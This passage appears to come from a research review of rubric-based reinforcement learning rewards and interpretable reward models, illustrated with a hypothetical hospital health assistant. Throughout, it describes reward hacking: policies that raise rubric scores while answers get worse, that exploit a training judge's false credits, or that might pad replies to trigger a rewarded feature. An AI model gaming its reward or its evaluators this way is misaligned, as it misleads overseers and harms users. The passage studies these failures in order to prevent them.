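Length alone does not explain the decline, because answers that were 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate. The drift penalty helped only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. A third judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave lower scores throughout but also rated the model trained on the sum far below the untrained one (14.4 versus 33.7). Scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge fell much less, from 78.0 to 69.8, so developers who evaluate a model with such a judge may miss most of the decline.

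The test of heavier weights shows that moderate reweighting fails, but it does not rule out that a weight larger than all the others combined would work. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5 percent of the total, and removed formatting and duplicate criteria. If all criteria began with equal weights, the critical ones would together have had about 38 percent of the weight after these changes, and the other criteria could still easily have outweighed any single critical one.

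Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found that judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, and attributed this to rubrics that omit important failings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criteria. Both explanations seem partly right. Regrouping the criteria recovered 8.9 points, but adding a single criterion without regrouping recovered 8.2. That criterion was whether a reply answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Combining it with ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* leaves the criterion out of its method because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria.

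Plain imitation did better still in medicine. A model was fine-tuned on sample answers from the same dataset, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on coverage. It did worse on tests outside its training, where the larger version lost 12 points on a set of difficult science questions. The sample answers came with the dataset, so a stronger model may have written them. Even so, using a rubric to choose among finished answers seems much safer than training a model to maximise its rubric score.

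### Requiring criteria together

ProRubric divides a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. Its reward is

R = (W₁g₁ + … + Wₖgₖ) / (W₁ + … + Wₖ)

where g is 1 if the reply meets every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights in the group. (If a criterion describes something to avoid, the reply meets it by avoiding it, and its weight counts as positive.) Each group is a conjunction, which a flat list of the same criteria cannot express.

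Suppose a group has four criteria, each with weight 1. The policy meets each of three easy criteria 90 percent of the time and the fourth, referring the person to emergency care, 10 percent of the time, and these events are independent. Under the plain sum, raising any of the four probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the expected total, before division by the total weight. If the group instead earns 4 points only when the policy meets all four criteria, raising the referral probability by 10 percentage points adds 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.29. Raising an easy criterion from 90 to 100 percent adds 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.03, which is one ninth as much.

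A conjunction still does not penalize faults that no criterion mentions, so a language model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. For example, a reply may fail a group if it presents an emergency as non-urgent, whatever else it contains. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points when the reward was a sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points under ProRubric. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness after training by 2.3 points.

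Larger groups prevent more compensation but give the policy less to learn from. With all the criteria in one group, every reply to a prompt received the same reward in about two thirds of the batches, which left GRPO nothing to reinforce. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. An infinite penalty in penalty logic also fails to distinguish between replies when every reply incurs it.

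ProRubric remains 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because it still adds up the groups. One of its rubrics, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, shows how much this matters:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

A reply that fails only the emergency group scores 174/233, or 0.75. A reply that fails only the group on possible causes scores 115/233, or 0.49. Missing the emergency lowers the score half as much as giving an incomplete list of causes, because each group's weight is the total weight of its original criteria. A reader can see this fault in the four lines and could fix it by changing one number.

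The published experiments don't quite test the formula above, because no program multiplies the individual verdicts. Instead, the judge reads a group's description, or the original criteria with an instruction that all must hold, and returns one verdict for the whole group. This leaves more of the logic to the neural network, and a failed group doesn't show which criterion the reply missed. The strict conjunction may not be essential, since partial credit within groups gave 36.3. A single overall rating with no formula did as well as ProRubric, and slightly better on Qwen3-8B (47.6 against 45.8). The experiments are good evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores, but they don't show that a better formula beats a judge's overall impression.

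### Where the effect is weak

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other domains, using four general criteria such as whether the reply addresses the main request first. The table shows the change from the untrained 4B model:

| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

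Medical rubrics often give points for merely mentioning something. Science rubrics require derivations, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. With the science rubrics, the model lost points on appropriateness by adding correct material that nobody had requested. Grouping the science criteria without rewriting them recovered little, so the wording mattered as well as the formula.

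*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain the improvement in writing. The four domains also differ in the length and style of their rubrics, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

The sum sometimes scored higher. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad coverage of a research topic, it scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. Judges also disagreed about which science answers were better. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the answers of the model trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while another preferred those of the untrained model in 90 percent of the pairs where it picked a winner.

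### Gates, dependencies and priority levels

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes another way to add structure to a rubric, besides conjunctions. The method, by Lv and colleagues (2026), uses a graph to mark some criteria as prerequisites for others. A reply gets less credit for meeting a criterion if it missed a prerequisite. For the health assistant, credit for advice about what to take to hospital could depend on whether the reply told the person to go there. Unlike ProRubric, this method requires someone to annotate these relations for every rubric.

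*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups criteria by the ability they test, such as using evidence. Each group gets equal weight, so an ability doesn't count more just because the rubric has more criteria for it. Training then gives extra credit for whichever ability is currently weakest. On science questions, this scored up to 7.6 points higher than methods that didn't use this structure. The method was not designed to stop high scores from compensating for low ones. Because the emphasis shifts during training, the rubric alone also no longer shows what the model is being rewarded for.

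Strict priority levels, as in answer set programs, seem to be untested as rewards for language models. They should work with GRPO in principle, because it rescales the scores of the replies to each prompt. Suppose a referral is worth 1,000 points, the right length 10 and the right choice about tips 1. If four replies all refer the person and score 1,011, 1,010, 1,001 and 1,000, their rescaled scores are 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, so length has a large effect. If the last reply instead omits the referral and scores 1, the rescaled scores are 0.59, 0.58, 0.56 and −1.73. Training then almost entirely discourages omitting the referral, and length has a large effect again once every reply includes one. An experiment might still reveal problems that this arithmetic doesn't show.

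### When the judge is wrong

All these formulas assume that the verdicts are correct. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

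| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge would have looked better in a check before training. It wrongly credited about 10 percent of all criteria on the untrained model's medical replies. That figure has a different denominator, but it also comes from a model that had not yet been rewarded for exploiting the judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary replies is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the replies that training will produce.

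In 33 percent of the mistakes, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a reply that met only one. In 21 percent, the judge accepted a reply that was only on the right topic, and in 18 percent it inferred a claim that the reply did not make. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake is a direct problem for ProRubric, which relies on the judge to detect when part of a group is missing. The judge might avoid some of these mistakes if it checked each criterion separately and a program combined the verdicts.

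*Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training and for the HealthBench results. Some of the reported improvement may come from replies that exploit the judge. The 7 percent gain on multiple-choice science questions is harder to explain that way, because each question has a known answer.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a judge's errors harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one that costs about 20 times as much graded the model's answers to separate test questions.

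With the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2 percent, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. If the training judge were always too generous by the same amount, the two scores would have kept moving together. By step 600, the training judge marked 88 percent of the criteria as met, and the stronger judge rejected nearly half of those. For only 2.5 percent of all criteria did the training judge make the opposite error of being too strict.

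The remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All replies to the same prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: wrongly marked as met | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: wrongly marked as met |
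|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward less reliably if that criterion is often dropped. Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three of them each have a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are absent only one time in eight. Dropping near-duplicates together raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. A method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled replies differ did worse than no remedy, with a score of 27.0 in medicine and 42.2 percent of criteria wrongly marked as met.

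Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5 percent, about 10 points above the later average with dropout, so stopping early would have helped more. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that doesn't require a second judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In their runs, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

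Most of the dropout results come from single training runs, and the stronger judge can also be wrong. Dropout also treats the referral like any other criterion, so a hospital using it would leave the referral out of the reward about half the time. Yang and colleagues mention exempting criteria that must always count, but did not test this.

### Repairing the formula and checking the judge

Dropout also doesn't fix the formula's faults. Before rescaling, dropping criteria at random gives, on average, a smaller version of the full sum, so easy-to-meet criteria can still compensate for an important one. A perfect judge would not have corrected the weights of 59 and 118 in the car-accident rubric either.

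A reader or a search program can find a fault in the formula without seeing any replies, and the designers can then change a weight or a group. Faults in the judge, such as counting a passing mention of hospital as a referral, don't appear in the formula, so the hospital has to compare the judge's verdicts with actual replies. It has to keep doing this throughout training because the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

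Repairing the formula can make a judge's error more harmful. Raising the weight of a referral from 8 to 13 keeps nine minor criteria from outweighing it, but a reply that gets the judge to credit a referral it doesn't contain then gains 13 points instead of 8. With strict priority levels, one false verdict at the top level outweighs everything below it. The formula still shows which verdict matters most, so the hospital could reserve its most reliable judge, or a doctor's spot checks, for the referral.

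## Experiments that make neural reward models readable

Some researchers try to extract something readable from a neural reward model, or from the comparisons that would be used to train one. Rubric methods instead begin with written criteria and use a neural network to judge whether responses meet them.

It matters whether the readable text sets the score or only describes it. Suppose the hospital already has a reward model for its health assistant, and software produces a short rule that ranks 95 of 100 sampled pairs of replies the way the network does. Researchers call this rate of agreement fidelity. The policy still trains on the network's scores. In the other five pairs, the network might give the higher score to the reply that makes the referral harder to find. Training would then push the policy towards such replies, and an auditor who had read only the rule wouldn't expect it. Deleting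 a bad line from the rule wouldn't change the network's scores. The hospital could instead train the policy on the rule, and then the rule's agreement with the doctors would matter more than its agreement with the network.

### Extracting rules from a trained network

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò and colleagues used the program ILASP to approximate neural models of people's taste in food. Each of 54 people sorted 21 Italian recipes in overlapping batches, which gave 210 labelled pairs per person. About 17 percent of the pairs were labelled "uncertain" because the batches didn't settle which recipe the person preferred. The researchers trained a small network for each person, and the networks averaged 83 percent accuracy on held-out pairs.

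ILASP does not look inside a network. It takes a sample of pairs with the network's answers and searches for a short list of weak constraints, here at most five, that reproduces those answers as well as possible. The researchers give this as a typical result:

```
:~ value(vegetables, V).            [-V@1, V]
:~ value(meat, V).                  [-V@2, V]
:~ value(difficulty, V).            [-V@3, V]
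:~ value(stewing, V).               [V@4, V]
:~ value(dairies, V), category(3).  [V@5, V]
```

V is the recipe's value for the feature, such as how prominent meat is in it, and a negative cost is a reward. In the standard notation the highest level counts first, so this person's strongest preference is to avoid dairy in first courses (category 3). They would choose any main course over a creamy pasta. Next comes a dislike of stewing, followed by a liking for difficult recipes, then for meat, then for vegetables. But the paper at one point describes level 1 as counting first, which would put vegetables at the top, so readers need to know which convention applies to understand even a five-line theory.

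A global explanation approximates the network across all pairs of recipes, while a local one approximates it around a single pair. To get a local explanation, the researchers add random noise to the features of the two recipes, collect the network's outputs for these variants, and use ILASP to fit a theory to them. The local theories use only features kept by a preliminary selection. The table covers the ten people with the most accurate networks and uses 105 training pairs per theory.

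| Explanation | Fidelity | Time per theory | Agreement with stated tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, all features | 72% | 1 h 42 min | 58% |
| Global, selected features | 74% | 16 min | 61% |
| Global, combined features | 72% | 13 s | 57% |
| Local, noise 1 | 66% | 16 min | 62% |
| Local, noise 0.1 | 86% | 3 min | 64% |
| Local, noise 0.01 | 97% | 4 s | 59% |
| Local, noise 0.001 | 98% | 4 s | 58% |

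Learning a global theory from 190 training pairs with all the features took over six hours, and its fidelity was only 65 percent. To reduce the time, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which recipes vary most. In the second row of the table, they used it to choose 15 of the 48 features. In the third, they gave ILASP the ten strongest combinations instead of individual features. This third method is very fast, but its constraints refer to mixtures of ingredients and cooking methods. To make them readable, the researchers name only the features with the largest weights in each mixture. The fidelity figure applies to the constraints before this translation, not to the text that a person would read.

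The 98 percent in the last row is less impressive than it looks. With so little noise, the variants are nearly copies of the original pair, and the network may give over 90 percent of them the same answer. ILASP can then pass the test with a single constraint that orders the original pair correctly, because that pair is all it is tested on. The results also leave out the 5 to 10 percent of pairs for which ILASP returned no constraints.

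The last column shows how well the theories match participants' stated tastes. Participants had rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. The researchers rebuilt each theory with these ratings in place of the learned weights and priorities, then counted how often the rebuilt theory gave the same answer as the original. As the noise falls from 0.1 to 0.001, fidelity to the network rises by 12 points but agreement with stated tastes falls by 6 points, so a theory can evidently follow the network more closely while describing the person less well.

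In a further test, ILASP learned from people's answers, without a network in between. It predicted 77.5 percent of held-out pairs correctly but needed about 43 hours per person. The constraints it learned could serve as an objective, but they would be about five points less accurate than the average network. The gap would probably be larger for the networks of these ten people, which were the best of the 54. The features were ready-made because recipes list their ingredients. The researchers note that raw text would need an extra step to extract features.

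### Principles extracted from comparisons

A language model can also look for the reasons behind a set of comparisons and write them down in English. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this in stages:

1. A language model sees a pair of replies and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as a preference for politeness.
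2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The model applies each principle to every pair and records which reply it favours, if either.
4. Software subtracts each principle's wrong votes from its right ones and keeps the best few as a "constitution".

Findeis and colleagues measure how much of the data the constitution captures by having the model use it to judge new pairs. On human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well with a constitution as without one. It already shared most of those preferences, so this result is weak evidence about the principles. The researchers therefore reversed every label and repeated the experiment. With principles drawn from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66 percent of new reversed labels, against 27 percent without them. With 324 pairs, the figures were 61 and 34 percent.

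That is a large effect, but the principles matched somewhat fewer labels than a perfectly followed instruction to "pick the worse reply" would have. Reversing the model's usual answers in that way would have matched about 73 percent of the labels in the first case and 66 percent in the second. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance. If a hospital trained a model on such a constitution, the objective would be the text together with a particular judge, as with a rubric.

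A reward model fine-tuned on the same small samples did worse than the constitution, though Findeis and colleagues think one trained on much more data might do better. They also call the constitution a lossy and non-unique compression. A different list of principles might reproduce just as many of the annotators' choices, so good agreement doesn't show that the annotators had these principles in mind.

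Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, instead look for recurring features of the replies using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an input by a few active features out of a large set. Across seven datasets, they find that a small number of readable features carry most of the predictive signal that black-box models find. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found five to ten such concepts in each of six datasets, such as a reply in several paragraphs with headers. The rest of the signal could easily include rare but serious cases. If one comparison in a thousand concerns a medical emergency, a description can omit referrals entirely and lose almost no predictive accuracy.

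### Scoring through named concepts

Another approach builds the readable part into the reward model. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, make every score pass through ten named concepts:

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

One network reads the prompt and the reply and estimates the concept scores c, for qualities such as correctness, verbosity, safety and readability. Another reads the prompt and sets the weights w. The formula computes the actual score from c and w. But the weights change from prompt to prompt, so an auditor has no fixed list of weights to check in advance and can read the breakdown of a score only after the prompt has arrived.

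For any one prompt the formula is also additive, so it can't by itself express the health assistant's preference about length. The concept network could still express it by letting its "verbosity" score depend partly on whether the reply contains a referral, but then the simple-looking breakdown would be wrong. Laguna and colleagues warn that such models are vulnerable to this kind of information leakage, in which a concept score contains more information than its name suggests.

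Labels are the main cost. UltraFeedback, the dataset they used, has 63,967 prompts, so labelling just one pair of replies per prompt on all ten concepts would take about 640,000 verdicts. The program therefore chooses which to request, 320 at a time, and a judge based on GPT-4o supplies them in place of people. The best method picks the labels with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two plausible versions of the model give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that reply A is safer than reply B. The average is 0.5, a full bit of uncertainty, but each version alone has only 0.47 bits. A label would help decide between them, for an expected gain of 0.53 bits. If both versions said 0.5, the gain would be zero, because no label could show which version was right. (The published formula subtracts the two quantities in the wrong order.)

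This method improved the concept scores faster than random choice did, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same. However, the experiment can't show how much accuracy the bottleneck would lose on real preferences, because the researchers constructed the preference labels as a weighted sum of the judge's ten concept scores. Real annotators may also care about qualities that those ten concepts leave out.

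*Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses software to find the features and then fits one fixed set of weights to 50 of them. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, "includes educational content" got a weight of 0.283 and "implies a misunderstanding" got −0.215. In SHP, another preference dataset, the largest weight was 0.217, for conveying surprise. A developer who wanted a sober health assistant could see from that weight that SHP was a poor choice.

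### Features inside the reward model

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes SARM, a reward model that doesn't require anyone to choose concepts in advance. The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of a language model halfway through its layers. They then discard the upper half of the model, freeze the autoencoder, and train the remaining layers and a weight for each feature on ordinary comparisons. A reply's score is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight. The version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any reply.

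This seems to reduce accuracy only a little. The table shows scores on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognise better replies. Skywork is a conventional reward model. ArmoRM combines 19 named objectives, much as the concept bottleneck combines ten.

| Reward model | Parameters | Overall | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 68.5 | 91.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 69.7 | 94.2 |
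| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 |
| SARM, smaller version | 2.7 billion | 64.2 | 58.6 | 87.3 |

SARM leads Skywork overall but trails it on two parts of the test, which a hospital might care about more than the others. The models also differ in depth and training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder. A closer comparison replaces SARM's autoencoder with an untrained layer of the same size, which lowers the overall score to 68.4.

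The sum is exact, but the feature labels are guesses. Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activate each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what they have in common. Feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a negative weight, and feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a positive one. The three sample passages for feature 60427 include a warning about requests for sensitive information and a proposal to discuss equality, but also a stock offer to answer any further questions. SARM takes its features from the end of the reply, where such offers usually appear. If the offer reliably activates the feature, a policy could raise its reward by ending every reply with such an offer, and a reviewer who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect it.

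*SparseRM* (2025) builds a smaller reward model from selected features of this kind. It lists the ten most prominent features for a test of truthfulness, and only four of them relate directly to whether a statement is correct.

The weights set the score, so a developer can change how the model scores replies by editing them. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Scores for the preferred replies to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly moved. Editing a rule that ILASP extracted would not have changed the network. Still, an auditor can't read 65,536 weights, and a feature that never fired on the sample passages has no description.

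### Contributions and causes

An ordinary reward model's score is already, in a sense, a sum of contributions from its layers, because each layer adds something to the network's final internal state and the last step multiplies that state by a list of weights. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that calculates each component's share of the score. The library can also test whether that share reflects the component's real influence, by replacing the component's activity on the better reply with its activity on the worse one and measuring how much the score changes.

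In two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, a component's share did not predict how much replacing it changed the score. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between share and effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For one pair of replies, the feed-forward part of Skywork's last layer had the largest share, 5.60, but replacing the late feed-forward parts had almost no effect. Replacing the feed-forward part of the first layer moved the score by 30.31, though its share was unremarkable.

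Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, in which parallel paths compensate when one late component changes. That explanation fits the last layer poorly, because only a normalisation step separates its output from the score, so no later component can compensate. A near-zero effect there may mean that one of the two measurements is faulty. The result is a good reason to distrust such shares until someone has checked them by intervention. But the test used only one pair of replies for each of three qualities in each model, so it is weak evidence of how often the shares are misleading.

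Labels may be unreliable here too. Nadaf looked for directions in the network's internal state that correspond to concepts, and measured how the score changed when the state moved along them. On Skywork, moving towards either "confidence" or "hedging" raised the score. Those are near opposites, so the directions probably capture something other than their labels. The library's tests for biases such as a preference for length use one to three pairs each, too few to establish a bias.

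The library can also split a score into sparse-autoencoder features, but Nadaf had not yet run that experiment. The negative result therefore doesn't directly apply to SARM. SARM's features feed straight into the score, so setting one to zero while the others stay fixed changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. But how a text activates the feature remains hidden.

### The logic of a training loss

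Researchers have proposed many variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), each with its own loss formula. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) translates such formulas into logical statements, including the formula for a variant called ORPO.

Let p be the probability that the policy gives to the preferred reply, and q the probability that it gives to the rejected one. ORPO compares the odds of the two replies. Apart from a separate term that trains the policy to imitate preferred replies, its loss depends on the ratio

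[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] = p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)]

We can treat "the preferred reply is acceptable" and "the rejected reply is acceptable" as statements with probabilities p and q. Multiplication becomes "and", and subtraction from 1 becomes "not". The top of the fraction means "only the preferred reply is acceptable", and the bottom means "only the rejected reply is acceptable". The ratio top / (top + bottom) is the probability that the preferred reply is acceptable given that exactly one reply is, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

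With p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the four possible cases give these results. CPO is another published variant, and the last column is a new loss inspired by the translation.

| Acceptable replies | Probability | ORPO | CPO | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.08 | ignored | counts for and against | success |
| Only the preferred one | 0.32 | success | success | success |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12 | failure | failure | failure |
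| Neither | 0.48 | ignored | ignored | success |
| Resulting probability of success | | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

All three losses encode the rule that the rejected reply should be acceptable only if the preferred one is too, but they differ in which cases count. The table also shows a weakness of the unconstrained version: a policy can satisfy it by making both replies improbable.

Richardson and colleagues prove that translating the logical form back into a loss gives the original formula, so making an existing loss readable does not reduce its accuracy. But the logical form describes only how training uses a comparison. It is the same whether the comparisons are about chest pain or poetry, and it contains nothing about referrals. The preferences themselves remain in the data and, after training, in the policy's weights.

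The logical forms are more useful to people who design losses. Richardson and colleagues found that DPO ignores certain cases for reasons that are hard to justify from first principles, and they calculated that up to 4.3 billion similar losses are possible. They tried four new ones on a model with half a billion parameters. A language model judge chose the best of them over CPO in 52 percent of comparisons. The unconstrained loss won 46 percent.

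### Finding faults

None of these experiments gave a readable reward model to one group of people and an opaque one to another, then counted the faults each group found. Fossemò and colleagues leave checks by lay users to future work. Kalra and Brown come a little closer to such a comparison in *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*. They learn reward functions as decision trees and report preliminary evidence that the tree helps in judging how well a reward matches human intentions, but neither of their two test domains involved language.

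Researchers have used these tools to find and correct faults in preference data and trained models. *What's In My Human Feedback?* showed that users of Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' replies, tend to vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, and models trained on the corrected data were 37 percent safer by their measure. *IR3* (2026) automates more of the work. It reconstructs the reward that a trained model seems to be optimizing, splits it into sparse features, and estimates how much each feature contributes to reward hacking (scoring highly for behaviour that nobody wanted). Its corrections reduced the hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3 percent of the original.

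In both cases, the readable description only had to point to a real fault, not serve as the objective. The researchers could then confirm the fault and repair it in the data or the network. An explanation with 74 percent fidelity can do that. If an extracted rule penalises referrals, the hospital can write pairs of replies that differ only in the referral and see how the reward model scores them. If the rule contains no such penalty, the hospital learns much less, because the reward model may still penalise referrals in the 26 percent that the explanation misses.
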